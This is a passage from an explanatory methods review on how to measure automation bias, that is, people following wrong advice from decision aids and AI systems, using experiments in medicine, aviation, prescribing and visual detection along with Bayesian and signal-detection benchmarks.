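Medical researchers use the term "negative consultation" for over-reliance in the outcome sense, where a clinician reaches a correct judgement and then overturns it because of wrong advice. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in a systematic review focused on healthcare, proposed the rate of such cases as a measure of automation bias. The measure has the advantage that lack of ability is a poor explanation for the error, since the clinician got the case right moments earlier. It remains a possible explanation because the first judgement may have been a lucky guess.

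Rosbach and colleagues used this measure in the pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite as evidence of strong automation bias. The participants, 25 of whom were pathologists, estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images unaided. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with predictions from a real AI system, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells.

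With the AI's help, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 38 aided estimates (7%), participants who had been on the correct side of 25% followed the AI to the wrong side. Rosbach and colleagues note that this rate is in line with the 6% to 11% that Goddard and colleagues found in other medical specialties.

The countdown did not change the rate of negative consultations, which was 19 in 280 estimates under either condition. The misled estimates were further from the truth under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points off instead of 19.4, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. But each condition had only 19 of these errors, and they varied so much that the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so a gap of 8 could easily be chance.

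There is firmer evidence that participants relied on the AI more when they had to hurry. Their average weight of advice, calculated with the formula that ignores direction, showed a statistically significant rise from 0.48 to 0.54. The weight was lower among more experienced participants, slightly lower when people had felt confident in their unaided estimates, and higher when they felt confident in their aided ones.

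The 7% is hard to compare with rates from other experiments, because the denominator includes estimates where the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. The imaginary doctor's three negative consultations are 3% of all X-rays but 30% of those where wrong advice could overturn a right answer. An aid that errs more often will produce a higher rate as a share of all cases, even if its users are no more gullible. The 25% cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary, because a change from 24% to 26% can count as a negative consultation but a change from 40% to 90% cannot.

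A more serious weakness is that nobody estimated the images a second time without the AI. Pathologists differ widely in such estimates, and the same pathologist may well give a different figure two weeks later. Some of the 38 reversals may therefore be ordinary inconsistency that happened to match the AI's prediction. The weight of advice has the same problem, because its formula counts any change in an estimate, in either direction, as reliance. Estimating the excess error would require a group that repeated the task unaided.

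### Does asking for a first answer change the result?

Most researchers show the advice immediately after the first answer, which leaves less time for estimates to drift. But people who have just committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who receive it with the case. They may have thought harder, or they may want to be consistent. In the MRI experiment, when radiologists' first answer was wrong and the advice was correct, they kept their answer several times as often as they changed it. Campagner and colleagues call this self-anchoring bias, but they asked for a first answer in all four of their experiments, which may have helped cause the bias.

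Agudo and colleagues directly tested whether the order of human judgment and AI advice matters. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI also assessed each case, and its assessment contradicted the witnesses in the last one. One group judged each case and then confirmed or modified the AI's assessment, while the other group did these two steps in reverse order.

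When the AI was wrong, 66% of people who judged the case before seeing its assessment were correct, compared with 37% of those who judged it afterwards. Seeing advice early therefore skews people's own judgement, so researchers who want an unaided answer must ask for it first. But judging first gave people little protection once they saw the wrong assessment. Their accuracy fell to 43%, not significantly better than the 34% among people who saw the assessment from the start.

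Few people in either group fully adopted the AI's wrong assessment (10 of 74 among those who had judged first and 15 of 76 among the others). Most of the other errors were ratings of "medium", which was the most common wrong answer. A score that counts only full acceptance of wrong advice would miss these errors.

The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases with clearer evidence and three wrong assessments. Of those who judged first, 21% accepted at least one wrong assessment, compared with 24% of those who saw the AI first. The difference is not significant, but the sample is too small to rule out a reduction of up to 13 percentage points. Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on food choices, in which people who judged first followed wrong advice less often.

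Asking for a first answer may therefore lower reliance in some tasks, so a rate measured this way may understate how often people follow wrong advice when it arrives with the case. Researchers can easily check this by randomly assigning some participants to receive the advice with the case and comparing the two groups' final answers on the wrong-advice cases.

Users' first answers can also become less independent of the AI as a session goes on. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients before and after advice from an AI. One version of the AI was trained on data with too many cases of dengue fever. The researchers noticed that repeated advice could influence later first answers, and included each case's position in the sequence in their analysis. If users have learned an aid's pattern of errors, they will make the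 same errors before it advises them, and a before-and-after score will count its influence as agreement.

### Omission errors

All of these scores assume that the aid has given advice to accept or reject, but omission errors occur when it gives none. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal article on automated decisions, describes a study of oncologists who read mammograms with a computer that marked suspicious areas. A significant number failed to act when the computer missed an irregularity, because they had become less vigilant. When an image was ambiguous, some were reassured by the lack of a mark that the patient needed no further examination.

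A before-and-after score can detect false reassurance. If a reader wants to recall a patient but changes their mind after seeing that the computer has marked nothing, the absence of marks has had the same effect as wrong advice. But the score will largely fail to detect a loss of vigilance, because readers who must give a first answer have to search the image themselves. To measure lost vigilance, the aid has to run from the start, as Skitka's monitor did in the flying task. The score is then the number of unmarked irregularities that readers miss, compared with the number a control group misses. The study also needs to count false alarms on normal images, because a reader who recalls every patient will miss nothing.

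## Control groups: what the same cases look like without the aid

Excess error is the difference between the error rates of the aid's users and of a control group on the same wrong-advice cases:

$$\text{excess error} = e_A - e_C$$

Here $e_A$ is the error rate with the aid and $e_C$ is the control group's error rate. The calculation for omission errors is the same but uses the cases where the aid should have given an alert and didn't.

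### The share of people led astray

Wrong advice can only mislead people who would otherwise have been right. If 30% of the control group err, that leaves 70% of people for the advice to mislead. Suppose that a share $s$ of them follow it into an error, and that everyone who would have been wrong alone is still wrong with the aid. Then

$$e_A = e_C + s\,(1 - e_C)$$

which rearranges to

$$s = \frac{e_A - e_C}{1 - e_C}$$

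If 60% of the aid's users err, compared with 30% of the control group, the excess error is 30 percentage points and $s$ is 0.30/0.70, or 43%. Equivalently, $s$ is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy with the aid to accuracy without it, or 1 − 40/70.

The derivation assumes that wrong advice never rescues anyone. This is a fair assumption for questions with two possible answers, where the wrong advice agrees with the wrong answer that the person would have given. It is less safe when there are many possible answers, because a strange suggestion can make people look again and find a mistake of their own. If wrong advice rescues a share $r$ of the people who would have erred alone, the formula becomes

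$$s = \frac{e_A - (1 - r)\,e_C}{1 - e_C}$$

With $r$ at 10%, the share led astray in the example rises from 43% to 47%, so the simple formula gives a minimum. It also gives only a total, because nobody can tell which of the aid's users would have been right without it.

*Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) reports error rates close to those in the example. The 56 participants wore augmented-reality headsets, which overlay images on the wearer's view, and searched for one object among 48 built from toy blocks. They studied a picture of the target for five seconds, then searched either unaided or with one of three cues: an arrow pointing to the target, a map marking its position, or an icon (a picture of the target that stayed in view). For half the participants, the cue was wrong on 17% of trials.

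Participants made errors in about 30% of searches without a cue, 60% with a wrong icon, and 92% with a wrong arrow or map. Warden and colleagues subtracted the no-cue rate from the other two and attributed half of the icon errors, and most of the arrow and map errors, to automation bias. Dividing the same differences by the 70% of searches that were correct without a cue puts the share misled at 43% for the icon and 89% for the arrow and map.

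The icon result is doubtful because the cued and uncued cases did not match. On wrong-cue trials, a lookalike replaced the target, so the right response was to report the target absent. In most, if not all, of the uncued searches, the target was present. The "wrong" icon also still showed the object participants were looking for. They may have chosen the lookalike simply because it looked right, in which case people without a cue might have chosen it just as often.

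The arrow result holds despite this objection. The icon trials contained the same kind of lookalike but nothing that pointed to it, so they can serve as a rough control for the arrow. The error rate in those trials was 60%, and compared with that baseline, the wrong arrow still misled 80% of the people who would otherwise have been right.

### Experiments with a control group

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published their flying experiment in 1999, and it became the model for later work because students with and without the monitor faced the same six critical events. Students without it detected 97% of these events, but Skitka's report to NASA is unclear on whether those with it detected 59% or 65%. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) supports the lower figure. It reports that students missed 41% of the events with the monitor and 3% without it, and that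 those with the monitor obeyed false prompts, known as commission errors, about 65% of the time. The 65% in the NASA report is probably this commission error rate in the wrong place.

The experiment had no control for commission errors because Skitka reasoned that people can only make them when they have an aid. Students without the monitor couldn't have obeyed a false instruction, but they could have pressed the same button at the same moment, and the researchers could have counted how often they did. The omission matters little here because the rate would almost certainly have been close to zero. The same goes for a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Aviation Today reports that virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Pilots don't shut down healthy engines for no reason, so nearly all of those errors were excess errors.

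A control matters much more when people often make mistakes without the aid. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, had 20 film readers examine 60 sets of mammograms with a computer that marked suspicious areas. When the computer failed to mark a cancer, the readers detected it only 21% of the time. Other readers, who saw the same films without the computer, detected 46% of these cancers, which were hard to see. The missing marks therefore seem to have prevented 54% of the detections that the first group would otherwise have made. Alberdi and colleagues collected the unaided readings in a follow-up study to clarify unexpected findings in the first. They did not randomly assign readers to work with or without the computer, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the readers.

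A smaller, more recent study avoided that problem by having the same people read with and without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations both ways. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If the medians are a fair guide, readers using the AI lost 45% of the detections they would have made without it.

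Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a smaller effect in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Wrong recommendations lowered the accuracy of participants' decisions from 89% to 70%, which corresponds to getting 21% of otherwise correct decisions wrong.

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) designed a control for both omission and commission errors. Each of their 120 medical students worked through nine patient scenarios, three with correct alerts, three with incorrect alerts and three with no alerts as the control. In every scenario, one medicine was dangerous for the patient and the others were safe. When the alerts were incorrect, the software flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one. Prescribing the dangerous medicine counted as an omission error, and withholding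 the safe one because of the false alarm counted as a commission error.

Without alerts, the students made omission errors in 49.1% of scenarios. Correct alerts reduced this to 8.3%, and incorrect software raised it to 77.8%. The students made commission errors, withholding the safe medicine, in 64.3% of scenarios when the software flagged it and in 7.4% without alerts. Some of these errors occur even without alerts because students sometimes leave out a medicine for reasons of their own.

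The scenarios with correct alerts show how much the aid helps when it works. Correct alerts reduced omission errors by 41 percentage points, and incorrect software increased them by 29. If these effects stayed the same whatever the mix of correct and incorrect scenarios, the software would reduce omission errors overall when it was right in more than about 41% of them. An experiment that compared only wrong advice with a control would have shown just the harm. An average over all cases can also mislead, by hiding harm. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, found that a detection tool's negligible average effect concealed benefits on some cases and harm on others.

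In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) applied the method to a language model. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Only some had access to an AI, and the researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong. Among participants who were not paid for accuracy, access to the AI reduced the share of correct answers by two-thirds, from 27.5% without it to 9.2% with it.

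The table puts these results side by side.

| Task | Accuracy without the aid | Accuracy when the aid is wrong | Excess error (percentage points) | Share led astray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying, events not announced | 97% | 59% | 38 | 39% |
| Military command, wrong recommendations | 89% | 70% | 19 | 21% |
| Mammograms, cancers not marked | 46% | 21% | 25 | 54% |
| Prescribing, dangerous medicine not flagged | 51% | 22% | 29 | 56% |
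| Prescribing, safe medicine flagged | 93% | 36% | 57 | 61% |
| Film questions, wrong answers from AI | 28% | 9% | 18 | 67% |

The film questions have the smallest excess error and the largest share led astray. Few participants knew the answers, so the AI could turn few correct answers into wrong ones, and the excess error could not have exceeded 28 points. Excess error is the better measure of the damage an aid does on a given set of cases. The share led astray is better for comparing how susceptible people are on cases of different difficulty, but it becomes unreliable when hardly anyone in the control group is right. If accuracy is 5% with the aid and 10% without it, the share is 50%. If accuracy without the aid were 8%, the share would be 38%, and at 12% it would be 58%. This is another reason to use cases that most people can solve unaided.

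The prescribing results also show how the no-rescue assumption can fail. A false alarm gave the students a direct link to a drug reference, and a student who opened it to check the safe medicine might then look up the dangerous one. If 10% of all students caught the dangerous medicine this way and would otherwise have missed it, the share led astray would be 66%, not 56%.

### When "I don't know" is an answer

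The calculation so far treats every answer as either right or wrong, but participants in the film experiments could also decline to answer. In the third experiment, with 843 people, Marcoccia and colleagues found that unpaid participants without the AI declined 32% of the questions, answered 28% correctly and answered 40% incorrectly. With the AI, participants declined 2%, answered 11% correctly and answered 87% incorrectly.

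Wrong answers therefore rose by 47 percentage points. About 17 of these points replaced correct answers, and the other 30 replaced admissions of ignorance. An accuracy score shows only the 17-point drop in correct answers. Which figure matters more depends on the setting. In a pub quiz, a wrong answer and a blank both score zero. A doctor who doesn't know can ask a colleague, but one who has a wrong answer may act on it. Researchers who allow people to decline should report the rates of correct, wrong and declined answers for both groups.

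### Matching the people and the cases

The subtraction is valid only if the two groups would have made the same errors without the aid. Random assignment makes the groups comparable on average, even on traits that nobody measured. If people choose whether to use the aid, those who use it may be less confident or less able, and their extra errors would look like an effect of the aid.

When people can decide how often to consult the aid, the sound comparison is between everyone randomly assigned access and everyone assigned no access. Comparing the questions on which participants asked with those on which they didn't would be misleading, because people ask when they don't know. In the third film experiment, unpaid participants with access to the AI consulted it on an average of 5.27 of the six questions, and their accuracy was 17 percentage points lower than that of participants without access.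 If access made no difference on the questions where participants didn't ask, the loss on the others was about 19 points. The fourth experiment can be used to check this estimate, because the AI's answer appeared automatically on every question. Accuracy was 27% without the AI and 7% with it, a loss of 20 points.

The cases have to match as well, as the augmented-reality experiment shows. The easiest way to do this is to give both groups the same cases, as in the flying task. When each person works both with and without the aid, a repeated case would no longer be new to them, so researchers have to rotate the cases between conditions. Lyell and colleagues randomly allocated their nine scenarios to the nine conditions for each student, so a particularly hard scenario was as likely to come with incorrect alerts as with none.

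Testing the same people with and without the aid largely cancels out differences in skill, so the experiment needs fewer participants. But the order can distort the result. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read mammograms first without an AI system and then, six weeks later, with it. The interval gives the readers time to forget the images, but any other change between the readings, such as in their familiarity with the test, is counted as an effect of the AI. It is better to have half the readers start with the aid. Lyell and colleagues randomised whether students did the scenarios without alerts first or last. Even then, people who begin with an aid may carry habits from it into the unaided cases. Separate groups avoid this problem but need a larger sample.

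Excluding participants from the analysis can also spoil a good design. In three of the nine prescribing scenarios, Lyell and colleagues interrupted the students with another task, but only if the student opened the drug reference. Of the 120 students, 36 never triggered the interruption in the scenario without alerts, compared with four in the scenario with incorrect alerts, and the analysis of interruptions excluded the scenarios in which this happened. The statistical test compared the same people, the 82 students who were interrupted under both conditions. But these students had opened the reference even when no alert prompted them, so they may be more careful than the rest, which makes the scenarios without interruptions the safer source.

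Borrowing a control group from an earlier experiment saves money, but the two experiments may differ in ways that affect the comparison. In a second study with the flying task, Skitka had 144 students work with the monitor, alone or in pairs, but included no group without it. The students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. The control group in the first study missed an average of 0.18, but those students flew eight trials instead of four and were each responsible for all the events.

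The film experiments show how misleading it can be to use a control figure from another experiment. Without the AI or payment, participants declined to answer between 17% and 44% of the same six questions, depending on the experiment. The 17% came from the experiment that also asked people how confident they were, which may have encouraged them to guess. In that experiment, the AI lowered the rate of declining by 16 percentage points compared with the experiment's own control group, but the reduction would have been 43 points compared with the previous experiment's control group.

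The groups with and without the aid should be treated the same in every other way, including pay. In the third film experiment, a reward of 10 cents for each right answer and a penalty of 10 cents for each wrong one raised accuracy from 11% to 16% among people with the AI, but made no significant difference among people without the AI. Comparing paid users with an unpaid control group would have mixed the effect of the AI with the effect of the money.

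### Results without a control group

Parasuraman and Manzey found two studies of physicians' searches hard to interpret because neither had a control group. The physicians answered clinical questions, searched electronic sources and answered again, and they changed some of their right answers to wrong ones. The searches may have misled them, but only a group that answered twice without searching could show how many would have changed their answers anyway.

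In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, using the standard BI-RADS categories. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

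Both figures in each pair come from radiologists who had the suggestions, so the experiment compared right advice with wrong advice but compared neither with no advice. Sánchez describes accuracy as falling from the first figure to the second and says the within-reader comparison has strong internal validity. That comparison does rule out differences between readers, but the gap of 60 percentage points for the inexperienced group combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If these radiologists would have read half the mammograms correctly without suggestions, each effect accounts for about 30 points. The right and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms, so the gap includes any difference in how hard those were to read.

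Dratsch and colleagues showed that the suggestions had a powerful influence, since nothing else plausibly explains a gap of that size. The effect of experience is less clear, because it might make radiologists much harder to mislead, or it might mostly make them better at reading mammograms. If inexperienced and very experienced readers would both have been right 70% of the time unaided, wrong suggestions misled 72% of the inexperienced readers who would have been right and only 35% of the very experienced ones. But if the inexperienced readers would have been right 40% of the time and the very experienced ones 80%, those shares would be 51% and 43%.

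*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes the unaided comparison that this experiment lacks. Nine readers each judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Because the two groups did equally well unaided, a difference in basic skill at these scans cannot explain their different responses to the false alarms. The figures are rough, with only 30 ratings per group in each condition, but they are better evidence that experience protects against automation bias than the larger gaps in the mammography experiment.

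Some researchers define automation bias in a way that assumes people would have answered differently without the aid. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of trainee doctors reading breast images, counts a response as automation bias whenever it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. Like the usual over-reliance score, this rule counts trainees who would have chosen the same wrong category without the AI, so the rate will be highest on the images that trainees find hardest.

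### Human advisers as a control

A group without advice shows whether advice causes errors, but not whether people respond to the machine or would take wrong advice from anybody. To find out, researchers give another group identical advice, including the same wording and errors, but attribute it to a person.

In an experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. In the trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, by contrast, only the AI label made a significant difference.

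*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) mainly compared algorithmic advice with human advice. In the first experiment, 605 people in the Netherlands made a simulated public-sector decision with a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. They followed the algorithm no more than the expert. A second experiment with 904 people and a third with 1,345 civil servants also found no extra deference to the algorithm. The third took place shortly after a national scandal over the authorities' use of an algorithm to check childcare benefits, which may have made civil servants warier of such systems.

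Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat these results as a lack of evidence for automation bias. That follows if automation bias means deferring to machines more than to people, but the algorithm's advice may still have done harm. Suppose that 30% of people err without advice and 50% err with the same wrong advice, whether it comes from an expert or an algorithm. Comparing the two advisers shows no difference, while comparing the algorithm with no advice shows an excess error of 20 percentage points. An agency deciding whether to introduce the algorithm needs the comparison with no advice. Comparing the advisers is more useful for learning why people follow the algorithm, or whether a warning about machines in particular would help.

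The result also depends on which human the AI is compared with. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger and colleagues (2024) told participants that their support in a simulated X-ray task came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI less and the novice least. The study would therefore have suggested a preference for machines if it had included only the novice, or for humans if it had included only the expert. The most informative comparison is usually with the person the AI would replace or assist in practice. To isolate the effect of the machine label, researchers should also tell participants that both advisers are equally accurate. Otherwise, participants may follow the AI more often just because they expect it to be more accurate.

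An experiment with three groups (no advice, human advice and AI advice) can answer both questions. It needs more people than either comparison alone, particularly to detect a difference between human and AI advice, which is often much smaller than the effect of receiving any advice. If money is short, the group without advice is the one to keep, because excess error cannot be calculated without it.

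### Caused by the advice, but not necessarily unreasonable

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the AI's effect in their experiments, because the AI's answers were usually wrong. But participants did not know that. Someone who can't remember the colour of the uniforms has no evidence against the AI's answer, and may have found such systems reliable on other questions. When the researchers tried the questions on three more advanced models, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others, so participants had some reason to expect a good answer. Unpaid participants also lost nothing by giving a wrong answer instead of declining.

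The medical students had much less excuse for following incorrect alerts. Lyell and colleagues had warned them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them always to check the drug reference and to believe it if the two disagreed. Yet the share misled by false alarms was 61%, slightly below the 67% for the film questions, where people took the best guess available to them.

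## The decision benchmark: when following the aid is the right choice

Researchers need a decision benchmark to judge whether people were wrong to follow an aid. The benchmark specifies when a well-informed person should follow the aid and when they should overrule it, given the evidence they have already seen. It does not address whether they should have checked more.

### When to overrule the aid

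Suppose an inspector examines a weld and is 95% sure it is sound, but an aid that is right 90% of the time reports a crack. Assume for now that the inspector's confidence is accurate, that the aid's errors are independent of the inspector's, and that a missed crack is as bad as a false alarm.

Let $p$ be the inspector's chance of being right before seeing the advice, and $r$ the aid's. The chance that the inspector is right and the aid wrong is $p(1-r)$, and the chance of the reverse is $(1-p)r$. They disagree only in these two situations, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

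$$P(\text{inspector right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)r}$$

For the inspector who is 95% sure, this is 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or 68%. They should overrule the aid, though with much less confidence than before. An inspector who is only 65% sure has a 0.065/(0.065 + 0.315), or 17%, chance of being right and should follow the aid. The formula gives exactly 50% when $p$ equals $r$, so the rule is to side with whichever of the two is more likely to be right.

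A rational user will therefore make some commission errors. Suppose the inspector checks 2,000 welds, and is 95% sure about half of them and 65% sure about the rest. The aid is wrong on 200 welds, 100 in each half. Where the inspector is 95% sure, the rational policy is to ignore the aid, which leads to five errors on the 100 welds the aid gets wrong. Where the inspector is 65% sure, the rational policy is to follow the aid, which leads to errors on all 100. The inspector's error rate on these 200 welds is 52.5%, compared with 20% without the aid.

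The rational policy therefore shows an excess error of 32.5 percentage points without any bias. Over all 2,000 welds, it is right 92.5% of the time, against 90% for the aid alone and 80% for the inspector alone, and nobody with the same information could do better. If an inspector showed an excess error of 40 points on this test, only 7.5 points would count as over-reliance. The rational policy also scores 0.59 on relative self-reliance, although the supposed ideal is 1.

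### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

An inspector can follow the aid as often as they should and still do badly, by following it on the wrong welds. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates this fault from following the aid too often or too rarely. The paper starts from a contradiction in earlier research. People with an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. But studies of individual errors find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which they call over-reliance.

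The framework treats each decision as a choice between the person's own first answer and the AI's. A person's reliance level is the share of disagreements in which they choose the AI's answer.

The next step is to calculate two standards of performance. The rational baseline is the score from the better of two fixed policies, always keeping one's own answer or always taking the AI's. The rational benchmark is the score of an agent who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the likelier one. The appropriate level of reliance is how often this agent follows the AI. People who follow the AI more often over-rely on it, and people who follow it less often under-rely.

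The weld inspector disagrees with the aid on 520 welds, and is 95% sure on 140 of them and 65% sure on the other 380. The rational agent follows the aid on those 380, a reliance level of 73%. The baseline is 90% and the benchmark is 92.5%, so combining the inspector's judgement with the aid's can add at most 2.5 percentage points, or 50 welds.

Guo and colleagues then calculate what a rational agent would score if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did. This constrained agent ranks the cases where the AI and the person disagree by how much more likely the AI is to be right, and follows the AI from the top of the list until it reaches the participant's reliance level. The rational benchmark's score minus the constrained agent's score is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The constrained agent's score minus the participant's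 score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

The table applies this to four ways of using the weld aid. It gives each loss as a number of welds, whereas Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the maximum possible gain from combining the sources so that they can compare different experiments.

| Inspector's policy | Reliance level | Right answers | Best possible at that level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
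|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 73% | 1,850 | 1,850 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follows the aid | 100% | 1,800 | 1,800 | 50 | 0 |
| Follows it on a random 73% of disagreements | 73% | 1,746 | 1,850 | 0 | 104 |
| Flips a coin in each disagreement | 50% | 1,700 | 1,771 | 79 | 71 |

The inspector who follows the aid on a random 73% of disagreements has the ideal reliance level but loses twice as many right answers as the one who follows it blindly. A researcher who looked only at the reliance level would find nothing wrong. Counting lost right answers also shows when a departure from the ideal level is harmless. If the inspector and the aid were both guessing, every reliance level would give the same score, so calling any of them excessive would be pointless.

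With real data, researchers have to estimate what the rational agent would know, and they can easily overestimate it. If each case is unique and the agent learns from the experiment's own results, it effectively knows the right answer to every case. It would get all 520 disagreements about the welds right, which would raise the benchmark from 92.5% to 98%. Guo and colleagues treat this version as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and test the agent's choices on data it has not seen. Their main results use the upper bound, but they report that the conclusions also hold with grouped cases. This check matters because a discrimination loss measured against the upper bound includes mistakes that nobody could have avoided.

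They reanalysed three experiments. In Lai and Tan's, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was so much better than they were that even a rational agent gained little from seeing the human answers. Such an experiment can show under-reliance but is a poor test of whether people add anything to the AI. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants benefited more from the AI's help when they gave a probability than when they gave a yes-or-no answer, so the form of the answer can affect how well people appear to use an aid.

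The most instructive of the three was by Bansal and colleagues, who gave people questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants did better with the AI than either did alone, but they achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They also followed the AI more often than the rational agent would, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. This over-reliance accounted for very little of their loss. Nearly all of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

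### Benchmarks from signal detection

When the task is to detect something, such as a knife in a bag, signal detection theory provides a benchmark that does not require estimating a rational agent's knowledge of every case. The theory assumes that each case gives the observer some amount of evidence, which is higher on average when the signal is present, and that the observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a cutoff. Sensitivity, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence with and without a signal, in standard deviations:

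$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into the matching point on a normal curve. Someone guessing has a $d'$ of 0, and someone with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a $d'$ of about 2. Unlike the hit rate, $d'$ doesn't improve just because a person says "yes" more often.

Suppose that the aid shares its evidence with the user and that the two make independent errors. The best strategy is to add up the two amounts of evidence, weighting each by its source's sensitivity. With a signal present, the average of this weighted sum is higher by $d'^2_{\text{user}} + d'^2_{\text{aid}}$, and the standard deviation of the sum is the square root of the same quantity. Dividing one by the other gives the ideal combined sensitivity:

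$$d'_{\text{ideal}} = \sqrt{d'^2_{\text{user}} + d'^2_{\text{aid}}}$$

A user with a $d'$ of 1.5 and an aid with a $d'$ of 2.0 can together reach a combined $d'$ of $\sqrt{2.25 + 4} = 2.5$. If half the cases contain a signal and neither the user's nor the aid's answers are biased, the user alone is right 77% of the time, the aid alone 84%, and the ideal combination 89%.

Most aids report only "yes" or "no", which discards some of their evidence. The best response is then to require less evidence of one's own to answer "yes" after the aid says "yes", and more after it says "no". The more reliable the aid, the larger this shift should be. This follows the same principle as the inspector's rule, that only strong evidence should outweigh reliable advice. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to *Leaving money on the table* (2026), gives the formulas. For the pair above,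 the maximum d’ is 2.27.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared people's performance with these ideals and with several cruder strategies. The table shows how well some of them would work for the same pair.

| Strategy | Combined $d'$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh both sources' evidence ideally | 2.50 | 89% |
| Shift the cutoff ideally after yes-or-no advice | 2.27 | 87% |
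| Always go with the more sensitive source | 2.00 | 84% |
| Defer to the aid as often as it is right (84% of cases) | 1.91 | 83% |
| Flip a coin whenever the two disagree | 1.74 | 81% |
| Ignore the aid | 1.50 | 77% |

In three experiments, 113 people judged whether speckled images were mostly blue or mostly orange. They worked both alone and with an aid, knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and received feedback after every answer. The aid raised their accuracy from about 84% to 90%, but they would have reached 93% by always copying it. Their sensitivity was about 1.0 below the ideal, and closest to what they would have achieved by deferring to the aid at a rate equal to its accuracy. They did no better when the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, or when they earned points for right answers.

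People's cutoffs show whether they followed the aid too much or too little, which low sensitivity alone doesn't show. In the first experiment, participants shifted their cutoff towards the aid's answer by less than half of the ideal amount, so they under-relied on it. The cutoffs also matched none of the strategies closely, so participants who scored about as well as the coin-flipping strategy weren't necessarily using it.

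The same shortfall appears in more realistic tasks. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), people searched X-ray images of bags for knives with an aid that was 93% reliable. Their performance came closest to the coin-flip strategy, the least efficient one considered, and stayed similar when the researchers changed the timing of the advice and how often bags contained a knife. *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments in which people judged whether two images showed the same person. People using a simulated facial recognition system never did as well as the system alone. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data and again found performance closest to the least efficient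 strategies.

People seem to adjust too little to how good the aid is. *Leaving money on the table* tested 127 participants on a detection task, varying the task's difficulty and the aid's reliability. Performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, which is when people had the most to gain from following the aid.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people generally defer to machines. They are compatible with the experiments on automation bias, because a person can accept some wrong advice while rejecting a larger amount of right advice. The tasks also differed, since people in the dot and baggage experiments had the evidence in front of them and little else to do, while Skitka's students also had to attend to a joystick task. The results do show that an experimenter who tests only cases where the aid is wrong may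 see apparent over-reliance in people who would do better by following the aid more.

### What users could have known

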